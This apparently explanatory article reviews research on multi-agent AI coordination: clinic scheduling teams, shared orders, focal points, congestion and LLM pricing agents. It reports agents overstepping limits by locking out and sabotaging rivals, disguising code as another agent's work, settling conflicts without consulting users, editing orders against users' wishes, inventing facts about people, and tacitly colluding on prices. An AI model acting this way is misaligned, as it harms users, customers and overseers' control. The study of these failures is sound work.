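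When Opus 5 agents failed, they usually booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department. Opus 5 may have been reluctant to move routine appointments partly because some belonged to other agents. The coordinator manages all the routine appointments itself, but an agent in a team often has to cancel another agent's appointment, and the booking system prompts it to confirm first. Opus 5 also left other users' jobs alone in the budget setting.

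Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them, scoring 81.0% against 69.5% on the runs that both kinds of team completed. For Qwen3.8-max the figures were 80.9% and 76.5%. Only GPT-5.6-terra did worse without messages, by about three points, and many of its agents in those runs had stopped responding. Agents without messages could still share information through the calendar and patient notes, which they all saw. If one agent noted Dennis's antibiotic on his record, any agent that opened the record would see it.

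Paliskara and colleagues do not establish why messages hurt, but one possible reason is that sending a message ended an agent's turn in their software. An agent that wrote to a colleague before booking a patient therefore had to wait until its next turn to book, and the clock could move on in the meantime. One of the instructions the researchers later tested tells agents to book an urgent caller before messaging anyone.

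The best set of explicit procedures raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3% and of Sonnet 5 teams from 65.3% to 91.8%. It instructed agents not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on news about a patient even when it came from another caller, and to book before ending the call. For Opus 5, three different sets produced almost the same result. All three contained the rule against alternatives, which probably accounts for most of the improvement. Both improved teams beat the ordinary coordinator, but the coordinator never received these instructions and might have improved too.

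### Agents that order before they read

In the last setting, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. One of them, Darius, has coeliac disease. According to a note available to his agent, the group should not spend its budget on expensive gluten-free meals for him, two plain side dishes are enough for him, and the others should eat properly. An order that follows the note costs $91.90.

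Darius's agent usually passes such a request on. In 94–99% of completed runs across the four models tested here, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it when it ordered in only 47–67%. All the agents work at the same time, and a message appears only when the recipient finishes its current turn, so an agent can fill the basket and pay for it while Darius's request is waiting. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% for agents that had not.

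The first pair of figures also shows that agents often failed to honour requests they had seen, so delivery is only part of the problem. In 65–77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent edited the order against the requesting user's wishes, for example by removing a dish the user wanted. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such edits. Agents also invented facts about people in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, according to another Claude judge.

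Giving agents written house rules helped somewhat. The rules told them to consult everyone before ordering and to ask a person's agent before changing that person's items. With the rules, Opus 5 agents honoured 58% of requests, up from 44%, and Sonnet 5 agents honoured 61%, up from 37%. But 73% of Opus 5 runs still contained an edit against the user's wishes, and more than 90% of both models' edits to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

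The researchers tested stronger remedies by repeating runs in which teams had failed. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the researchers also repeated the same runs with nothing changed.

| Change | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
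| The same, plus notes on each item and approval from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Having a lead agent made no real difference, because the lead can also place an order before reading its messages. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages prevented most of the failures.

### Why no remedy worked everywhere

| Setting | Team lead | Written instructions | Forced reading of messages |
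|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Large gain | Not tested without a lead | Not tested |
| Release queue | Loss without guidance | Large gain when they gave the order | Not tested |
| Clinic | Not tested | Large gain | Not tested |
| Group orders | No gain | Moderate gain | Large gain |

Each remedy worked where it supplied what was missing. The budget teams lacked anyone to set priorities, the clinic agents needed clear permission and a duty to displace routine patients, and the ordering agents needed to read their messages. Forcing an Opus 5 clinic agent to read its messages would probably do little if it already has all the facts. The term "lead" also refers to different roles, since the budget lead decided how to divide a resource and the ordering lead only controlled the final step.

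The researchers designed the remedies after studying how the teams failed, and they left several combinations untested. An operator can't count on finding a remedy that works in every setting, if one exists, before seeing how a particular team fails. Someone must also be able to impose the remedy, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that a lead may not be available when agents with different owners simply meet on a shared system.

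These outcomes are mostly the combined result of the agents' separate actions. No agent chose to spend the night's budget on unfinished jobs or planned to leave Darius's request unread. The wasted budget still counts as a conflict under Hammond and colleagues' strict definition, but the agents weren't fighting, and most of the users had left them room to compromise.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

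Anthropic removed that room in another experiment from its August 2026 report, which also describes the swarms that searched for security flaws and built games. Anthropic gave three copies of one model a Python program on a shared server and asked one to rewrite it in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Only one version could end up running. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed, and each had enough control over the server to shut the others out. Anthropic did 120 runs with each of six Claude models, and each run lasted up to four hours.

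In every model's runs, the agents soon found their work undone and assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They protected their own versions and attacked the others by blocking each other's accounts, writing programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, and disguising some of their own code as something harmless or as another agent's work. The conflict started from three ordinary instructions and escalated because each attack gave the victim more evidence of hostility and a reason to respond more forcefully.

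Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Truce.** All three agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Force.** One agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity.** All but one agent refused to continue.
- **No settlement.** The conflict was still going on after four hours.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs. The older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did much worse. About 60% of their runs were settled by force, according to Business Insider figures quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage*, and dozens more were never settled. Opus 4.8 and both Mythos models mostly finished within two hours.

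The truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because Anthropic classified runs by their final state. In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and made peace. A user whose agent had been locked out would probably still call that a conflict. More capable agents can also use force faster. The ability to reach a truce doesn't simply follow general capability. According to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the results, Sonnet 5 came second to Mythos 5 at reaching truces, ahead of the larger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

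*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that these percentages cannot show how often such conflicts happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose the clashing tasks and gave the agents control of the server. They measure what happens once a conflict has begun. Anthropic took the idea from behaviour it had seen in a real deployment but does not describe the case.

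### How some agents reached a truce

The agents had no forum or direct messages, but all of them could leave text on the shared server. In many of the runs that ended well, an agent wrote an explanation in a file or in the description of a code change. It apologised for its attacks, removed its harmful programs, described the conflicting instructions and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had behaved badly.

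An agent that finds its program replaced by a TypeScript version can conclude that it has an enemy, in which case a stronger defence makes sense. It can also conclude that another agent has instructions to install TypeScript, and a truce depended on this second explanation. A stronger defence would provoke the other agent without changing its instructions, so only a decision about which language to use can end the fight. Anthropic suspects that the older models kept escalating because they failed to consider the other agents' goals.

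These truces are the closest case so far to shared understanding. Each agent seems to stop because it correctly understands what the others are trying to do and expects them to stop too, but the experiment does not prove this. Newer models may just be more inclined to apologise and ask for help, whatever they believe about their rivals, and Anthropic does not say whether it trained them to cooperate. An experiment could test this by telling some agents the others' instructions at the start. If misread intentions cause the fighting, those agents should fight much less.

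### A contest with losers

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents went beyond a ceasefire and agreed to build the program in all three languages, measure each version's performance and keep the best one. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that binds the parties to accept a result before they know what it is. It can end a conflict that no agent would end by giving up, because every agent keeps some chance of winning. When Rust won, the Go and TypeScript agents handed over the program as agreed.

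The contest that the other agents accepted was less neutral than it looked. The Rust agent's private reasoning shows that it proposed the contest partly because it thought Rust would probably win. In that reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing measurements that suited it.

*The Agents Called a Truce* regards the result as a failure for two of the three users, whose agents abandoned their instructions without asking them. This is right about the contest, but not about truces in general. Only one language could win, so at least two users would be disappointed however the conflict ended, and continued fighting could easily have left all three with nothing that worked. The main issue for the users is who decides which of them loses. They can still make that choice if the agents stop, clean up and ask for a human,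 but not if the agents settle it with a contest. Anthropic's 98% figure counts both outcomes as truces, so it doesn't measure how often users kept control.

The contest can still be defended because it produced a working program, and performance is a common reason for moving away from Python. If no human can be reached for days, a user might also prefer a fair contest to a stalled project. But no user had asked for the fastest version. A user might want Go because the engineers who will maintain the program know it, and a speed test doesn't measure that. By going along with the contest against their users' instructions, the losing agents came close to collusion.

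An agent can give way and still follow its user's instructions. In the computing budget case, the sensible plan leaves Omar and Rosa with nothing finished, but Omar had told his agent to drop as many jobs as necessary and Rosa had said that Friday was fine. The Go agent had no such permission. A group can therefore score highly while serving all of its users well or some of them poorly, depending on what each user had authorised.

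When an agent says it has permission to concede something, that must be true. In the group orders, agents regularly invented facts about the people they discussed. If an agent falsely claims that someone doesn't mind, the resulting agreement can look like a good compromise to every agent involved. Users can catch this only if their agents report what they gave up and why. Several users in the budget scenario asked for such reports.

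*The Agents Called a Truce* proposes rules that agents cannot negotiate away. They include limits on each agent's access, conditions under which it must stop and consult a person, and an independent check that the result is what the user wanted. The duty to consult matters most for the three programmers' agents. If they had not controlled each other's accounts, they could not have locked anyone out, but they could still have kept replacing each other's versions until someone chose a language.

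## Agents that must match or spread out without talking

The three coding agents that fought over a server could leave each other notes, but many agents have to choose at the same moment without communicating. Sometimes they need to make the same choice, as when two assistants must each guess where the other will save a file. At other times they need to make different choices, as when a hundred agents want to use a server that has room for sixty.

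### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling made the matching problem famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one matching game, two players who cannot communicate each choose a whole number from 1 to 100, and both win a prize if the numbers are the same. Players who chose at random would win 1% of the time. Every matching pair is a Nash equilibrium with the same prize, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer one number to another. Yet people often choose 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers, called focal points, stand out.

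A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. A player who likes 37 should still choose 1 if the other player will probably choose 1. Experimenters therefore compare what players choose freely with what they choose when trying to match.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores 1 on average, and complete agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives average scores for players who were trying to match a partner.

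| Players | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Three Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Two Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama, with a cultural prompt | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen, with a cultural prompt | 2.80 | 2.31 |

Models from one family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. When the researchers pooled answers from seven models in three families, the models still matched each other about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

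One Nottingham question offers a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than when they picked a prize without trying to match. Another question lists the years 1978 to 1981 and 2000. Many people chose 2000, while models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. So an option can stand out to a model for a reason few people would think of.

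More reasoning did not help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option on its list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists so a partner might have a different option first.

The cultural prompt helped much more. It described the model as coming from Nottingham or Amsterdam, and its partner as a person from the same city. On a question about times of the week, models that had been split between two answers nearly all chose Saturday night, as people do. The prompt changes both the agent's supposed background and its supposed partner, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The prompt also made some answers too clever. With high reasoning, gpt-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

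Matching other agents is also different from matching people. When Aharon and colleagues mixed gpt-oss-120B's answers with human ones, the Nottingham score was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The cultural prompt reduced the difference to 0.49.

### A signal with two natural meanings

Two models can also fail to coordinate because they have different focal points. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game with two players, Alice and Bob, who share one score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal to Bob without affecting the score by switching a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

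Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 for certain. If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as she intended with probability *p*, they can expect

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 3/4. This happens to be the same threshold as in the stag hunt. Players who have never agreed what the light means have no grounds for such confidence. At *p* = 1/2, the signal is worth nothing.

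Many models used the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided it naturally meant the dog. Gemini does well with a copy of itself because it uses the same code every time, but this success is weak evidence of how it will do with other partners.

GPT-5.2 lacks even that consistency. It normally removed the wall in about 75% of games, but when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the figure fell to about 5%. It also turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. Its choices clearly depended on what it had been told about its partner, which suggests it was acting on expectations, but those expectations were wrong, and shared understanding requires correct ones.

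Being good at other tasks doesn't reliably make a model good at this one. The much smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B nearly always removed the wall in the basic game. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### A total that identical guesses cannot reach

In some tasks, agents must act differently from one another to reach a common goal. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which each agent proposes a whole number and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's numbers or know how many agents there are.

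Suppose ten agents must each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to 63. If they all propose 6, the total is 60, and if they all move up to 7, it is 70. Agents that always choose alike could alternate between these totals forever. They succeed if three propose 7 while the other seven stay at 6, so they have to react differently to the same feedback. Groups of people do this by settling into different roles.

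Riedl asks when such a group is more than a collection of individuals. The answer depends on *synergy*, which is information that several agents' choices carry together but not separately. For example, if a lamp lights only when two fair coins match, someone who sees one coin still has a 50% chance of guessing whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both coins knows.

Riedl applies the same idea to the information that two agents' current guesses give about their next guesses. This information has four parts: what only the first agent's guess gives, what only the second's gives, what either gives on its own, and what only the two together give. Riedl compares the fourth part, called synergy, with the amount in shuffled records, where any link between the agents is accidental. Another measure captures how much three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the whole group's next error.

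The main experiment had 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a personality, with a name, an occupation and values. In the final third, each agent had a personality and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

Riedl found synergy under all three prompts, but the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only with the added instruction. Agents in these groups also differed from each other most consistently. However, the groups did not solve the game significantly more often. A further analysis suggests that the instruction may have helped a little by raising synergy, but the evidence falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

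The evidence for synergy has limits. One test checks whether the group's error predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the usual 5% threshold, and chance alone should produce about 5%, so the finding depends on pooling the groups. The experiment also never gave the instruction to agents without personalities, and the instruction may work only when agents already differ. Riedl notes that very simple learning systems can produce synergy too. The measure can therefore show that agents' choices fit together, but not that the agents understand each other.

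Agents can also think too much about the others. Some agents running Qwen3, a reasoning model, got stuck in endless loops trying to reconcile their own search with the group's confusing feedback.

### When agents choose alike and should not

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested matching and spreading out with the same questions. "Monoculture" here means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The researchers asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a number and nine other things. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as a partner, or for giving a different one. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

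| Players | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Most of the copies' success at matching comes from correlated behaviour, since they agreed 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. Some of the rest looks more strategic, because models gave up their usual answers for one that a partner could more easily predict. When they could name any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8% of the time if they didn't have to match, but 78.8% of the time if they did.

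Telling models that they were playing an identical copy led them to write more about being copies but hardly changed their answers. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 points in the other.

In the differing task, the models usually wrote down a sensible plan to choose an obscure answer. But two copies looking for an obscure city may well choose the same one. Copies of Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer 93% of the time, compared with 11% for copies of DeepSeek-R1.

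These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones do better at simple games. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing copies of themselves. When the players had to choose different actions, several small open models scored close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. Two copies that read identical prompts and choose independently between two actions can differ at most half the time on average. A near-perfect score therefore suggests that a difference in the prompts, such as being Player 1 or Player 2, led the copies to choose differently. The researchers tested larger teams only with open models, and most of those did worse than the game-theoretic benchmark once each agent had three actions to choose from.

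Anthropic saw the same similarity in agents doing ordinary work. In the early game-building run where branch names collided, 18 of 30 agents had chosen the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

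The tendency that produces harmless repeated story titles can also overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. This ratio exaggerates how much work went undone, because a single waiting job can generate thousands of requests. At 30 a second, one program makes 2.4 million in about 22 hours. Requesting more often makes sense for one agent in a crowded queue, but when every agent does it, the queue gets worse for all of them.

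Similar agents can do harm even without congestion. Ballestero and colleagues give an example of two firms whose AI agents screen job applicants by reading either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different sources, they don't make the same mistakes, and 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same source. Similar agents might also match each other's prices without communicating, or all sell the same asset at once.

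### The bar with sixty seats

Economists have a standard model for the crowded queue. In 1994, W. Brian Arthur described people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. *Shedding light on El Farol* analyses a version with 100 customers and 60 seats. Customers decide independently, and an evening at the bar is worthwhile only if it isn't overcrowded.

When agents need to spread out, an expectation they all share turns out to be wrong. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* explains that if everyone expects a bar to be crowded, nobody goes, and if everyone expects it to be empty, they all go. Agents that reason in the same way from the same information therefore can't all be right. People cope fairly well with similar problems. In the experiments that *The Coordination Gap* (2026) reviews, where people chose whether to enter a market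 with limited capacity, the number of entrants settled near capacity even though individuals remained hard to predict.

The effect of likeness on the size of the crowd is easy to calculate. Let each of *n* agents go with probability *p*, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are always the same. The variance of the total is the sum of the *n* separate variances, each *p*(1 − *p*), plus a covariance of *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. That gives

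$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho].$$

With *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.6, independent choices give a variance of 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so attendance is usually between 50 and 70. With *ρ* = 0.2, the bracket equals 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the variance is 499 and the standard deviation is 22.3. Average attendance is still 60, but evenings with 40 or 80 customers are common.

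One way to get *ρ* = 0.2 is for all the agents to make the same choice on one evening in five and choose independently on the rest. Everyone would then come on 12% of evenings and nobody on 8%. More than 60 customers would come on about 49% of evenings, compared with 46% if all choices were independent, so correlation hardly changes how often this bar is too full but makes the worst evenings much worse.

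Adding more agents doesn't solve the problem, because only independent variation averages out in a large group. With 10,000 independent agents and 6,000 seats, the standard deviation is 49, less than 1% of capacity. With *ρ* = 0.2, it is about 2,190, or 37% of capacity, the same proportion as with 100 agents.

Correlated choices also require more spare capacity. Suppose an operator wants average attendance to be two standard deviations below the limit of 60. Independent agents can each go with probability 0.5, which fills 50 seats on average. With *ρ* = 0.2, the probability has to fall to about 0.22, which leaves nearly two thirds of the seats empty on a typical evening.

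### Language models in a crowd

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran small versions of the El Farol bar problem with language models that could not communicate. With four agents and room for two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded capacity in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that decided by coin toss would exceed it in 31.25%.

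Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning made the agents move together, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the agents also went too often. Every overloaded round has at least three agents attending, so the larger models' average attendance was at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, for two places. Personality prompts had a large effect on attendance. Among groups of three agents with one place, those given optimistic personalities overloaded it 89% of the time, and those given cautious ones 25%. The comparison of model sizes is unreliable because the runs also differed in personalities and in how the researchers added randomness.

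In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), by contrast, 20 agents could talk to each other and formed social groups. Attendance hovered slightly above the bar's capacity, according to Mori and Johnson's summary.

The minority game simplifies the bar problem further by setting capacity at half the number of agents, so the smaller group wins (*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*). In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) used the game to study how much a better model helps when competitors have it too. In each round, 11 agents chose side A or B, gaining a point on the less crowded side and losing one on the other. They could see which side had won each of the last three rounds. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

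| Pro agents among the 11 | Pro's average score minus Flash-Lite's | Correlation between Pro agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | none to measure |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 0.25 |

A single Pro agent may have had a small advantage, though one well within the range of chance. Six Pro agents did clearly worse than the Flash-Lite agents they outnumbered. The correlation between Flash-Lite agents was close to zero.

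A simple model explains why an advantage can disappear. Suppose weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + *ε*, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability *q*. This works until there are so many stronger agents that their side becomes the crowded one. In a large population, that happens when their share passes

$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon + 2q - 1}.$$

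Chong and colleagues estimated *ε* = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737, which gives a threshold of 0.14. This falls between one agent in 11 and two in 11, which is where the advantage vanished. The estimate is rough because each condition had only one to three runs, and the true threshold could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25. The reversal doesn't prove that Pro could tell where the others were leaning, because six agents that follow any common rule form a majority of 11 and so lose together.

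When all 11 agents ran Pro, the correlation was 0.16. The variance formula gives a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of coin tosses, and the measured ratio was 2.59. Each agent lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 in a group of Flash-Lite agents. Agents choosing by coin toss would have lost about 0.25, so the group of stronger models did worse than chance.

### Randomising, mixing models or agreeing on a rule

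The table uses the formula to compare the main remedies at the bar with 60 seats. In every case, average attendance is 60, copies of one model have a correlation of 0.2, and different models are independent.

| Arrangement of the 100 agents | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|
| One model | 22.3 |
| Two models, 50 agents each | 16.1 |
| Ten models, 10 agents each | 8.2 |
| Independent random choices | 4.9 |
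| A rota | 0 |

Random choice needs no communication and works for any number of agents, but language models are bad at it. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number in the minority game. The correlation between Pro agents fell to 0.01 in groups with two of them and to 0.09 in groups with six, but barely changed in groups with three. Pro did not regain its advantage. Its choices matched the obvious rule (play A if the number is below one half) only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. Mori and Johnson recommend having the model set the probability and an ordinary program make the draw, which avoids this weakness.

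A more elaborate prompt also helped in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues. They asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, and copies of a model gave the same answer 12% of the time instead of about 26%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but it did so even in the matching task, where agreement was the goal. An operator therefore has to know whether the agents need to match or spread out before making them less predictable.

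Mixing models also makes matching harder. Pairs of different models collided in only 8% of the tasks that required different choices, compared with 27% for copies of the same model, but their success rate at matching was 52%, compared with 72% for copies. The table also overstates the benefit of mixing because it treats different models as independent. Different models agree far more often than people do, and Chong and colleagues cite evidence that the correlation between models' choices rises with capability. An operator who switches from one model to ten may therefore see a smaller improvement than the table's fall from 22.3 to 8.2.

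An agreed rule can do better than chance. If the agents are numbered from 1 to 100, a rota can send exactly 60 of them to the bar each evening and give everyone three evenings in five. The agents don't have to talk on the night, but they need to know their own numbers and follow the same rota, so someone has to settle both beforehand.

The rule need not mention the particular task. Hayler and colleagues gave their agents a shared text of general principles for coordinating with strangers. Pairs of different models that had this text consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game and collected the safe 5 points. The text worked because it led both players to stop relying on the light as a signal. They had never agreed on the light's meaning, and the text didn't define it.

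Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such protocols, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. A forum alone is not enough, since the agents that built so many ray tracers and compilers could communicate, and those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents also need a reason to follow the rule. In the job queue, an agent that asks more often than the others may get its jobs through first, so the queue's software would probably have to enforce a limit on requests, like the cap on commands in Heng's experiment. Branch names are easier because an agent that adds its own number to the name avoids every collision and gives up nothing.

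## Agents that set prices

Agents that share a crowded queue do better when they act differently, but sellers can gain by all charging the same high price, at their customers' expense. This collusion is explicit if the sellers agree on the price in words, and tacit if they reach it without an agreement. Competition law mostly forbids explicit collusion, so it matters whether pricing agents can collude tacitly.

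### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose two sellers offer the same product and customers always buy from the cheaper one. If both charge what a monopolist would, they split a profit of $120 a week. Either could cut its price by a cent and take nearly all of the $120. If they competed for only one week, each would have a reason to undercut the other at any price above cost, so the price would fall to cost.

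The calculation changes if they meet every week. Suppose each seller keeps its price high until someone undercuts, and from then on charges only its cost, so that nobody earns anything. Undercutting then brings in $120 once, while holding the price brings in $60 every week. To compare the two, economists use a discount factor *δ*, the value now of a dollar that arrives next week. It also allows for the chance that the market ends before then. The weekly $60 is worth 60 + 60*δ* + 60*δ*² + ..., which adds up to 60/(1 − *δ*). If *n* equal sellers share a monopoly profit of *π*, undercutting does not pay as long as

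$$\frac{\pi}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge \pi, \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

To hold the price, two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and eight need at least 7/8. At *δ* = 0.8, each of two sellers can expect 60/0.2 = $300 from holding the price, which is more than the $120 from undercutting. Each of eight sellers gets $15 a week, worth $75, and does better by undercutting.

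Real products usually differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rivals keeps some of its customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates such a market with four sellers. Each earns 0.201 per round if all charge the monopoly price and 0.082 under competition. A seller that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price can earn at most about 0.355 in that round, according to the paper's demand formula. It gains 0.154 once and loses about 0.120 in every later round, so undercutting does not pay if *δ* is at least 0.56. If the four sellers' products were identical, *δ* would have to be at least 0.75.

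The condition shows only that high prices can last. Competitive prices are also an equilibrium at any discount factor, just as everyone playing safe is an equilibrium in the stag hunt. Sellers still need a way to reach the high price and a reason to expect that undercutting will lose them money.

### Measuring collusion in the first pricing programs

Researchers place a market between competition and monopoly with a profit index:

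$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi}-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ is their profit in the competitive (Nash) equilibrium of a single round, and $\pi^M$ is their profit at the monopoly price. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In Lee's market, an average profit of 0.141 would give an index of about 0.5. The index can also be low when prices are high, because sellers who charge more than the monopoly price lose customers and earn less profit.

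Emilio Calvano and colleagues used this index in a 2020 experiment with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method. Two Q-learning programs that could not communicate learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to the high price. This looks like the punishment that the theory requires.

Other economists doubted that interpretation. A Q-learning program tries prices at random, but less often over time. If it stops experimenting before it learns that undercutting is profitable, prices can stay high without any threat of retaliation. Lee lists several studies that reproduced seemingly collusive prices in this way, or found that the result depended on whether a program also learns from what other prices *would* have earned. Customers overpay in either case, but a better learning program would solve the problem only if poor learning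 caused it.

Pricing programs can be slow to learn. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market for identical products and ran each pairing for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include a program called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price, but pairs that learned only from their own profits or rewards took a median of 600,000 rounds to get there. Two copies of UCB stayed near the highest allowed price to the end.

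### Language models reach high prices within 300 rounds

Language models need no such training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) places two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 rounds, both agents set a price at the same time. Each agent sees both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the previous 100 rounds. It also writes plans and insights that it can read in the next round. The prompt sets the goal of maximizing long-run profit and gives the cost per unit. It does not mention collusion, describe how demand works or identify the competitor as a program. The agents cannot exchange messages.

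Fish and colleagues first tested five models in a market with a single seller. GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, and the other four never did. GPT-4's success makes it less likely that its high prices against a competitor were just the result of poor arithmetic.

Fish and colleagues then tried two versions of the prompt, 21 times each. One ends by warning the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encourages risky or aggressive experiments and adds that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the warning about profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The remark about sales gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profitability prompt also answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether undercutting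 sells more.

| | Average price | Average profit per seller | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (theory) | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly (theory) | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026 at a high reasoning setting, and it still charged well above the competitive price. Its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's had been with the same prompt. GPT-5.2's median price was only 1.72 and its median profit was 29.19, so a few runs with very high prices may have raised the average price while lowering the average profit.

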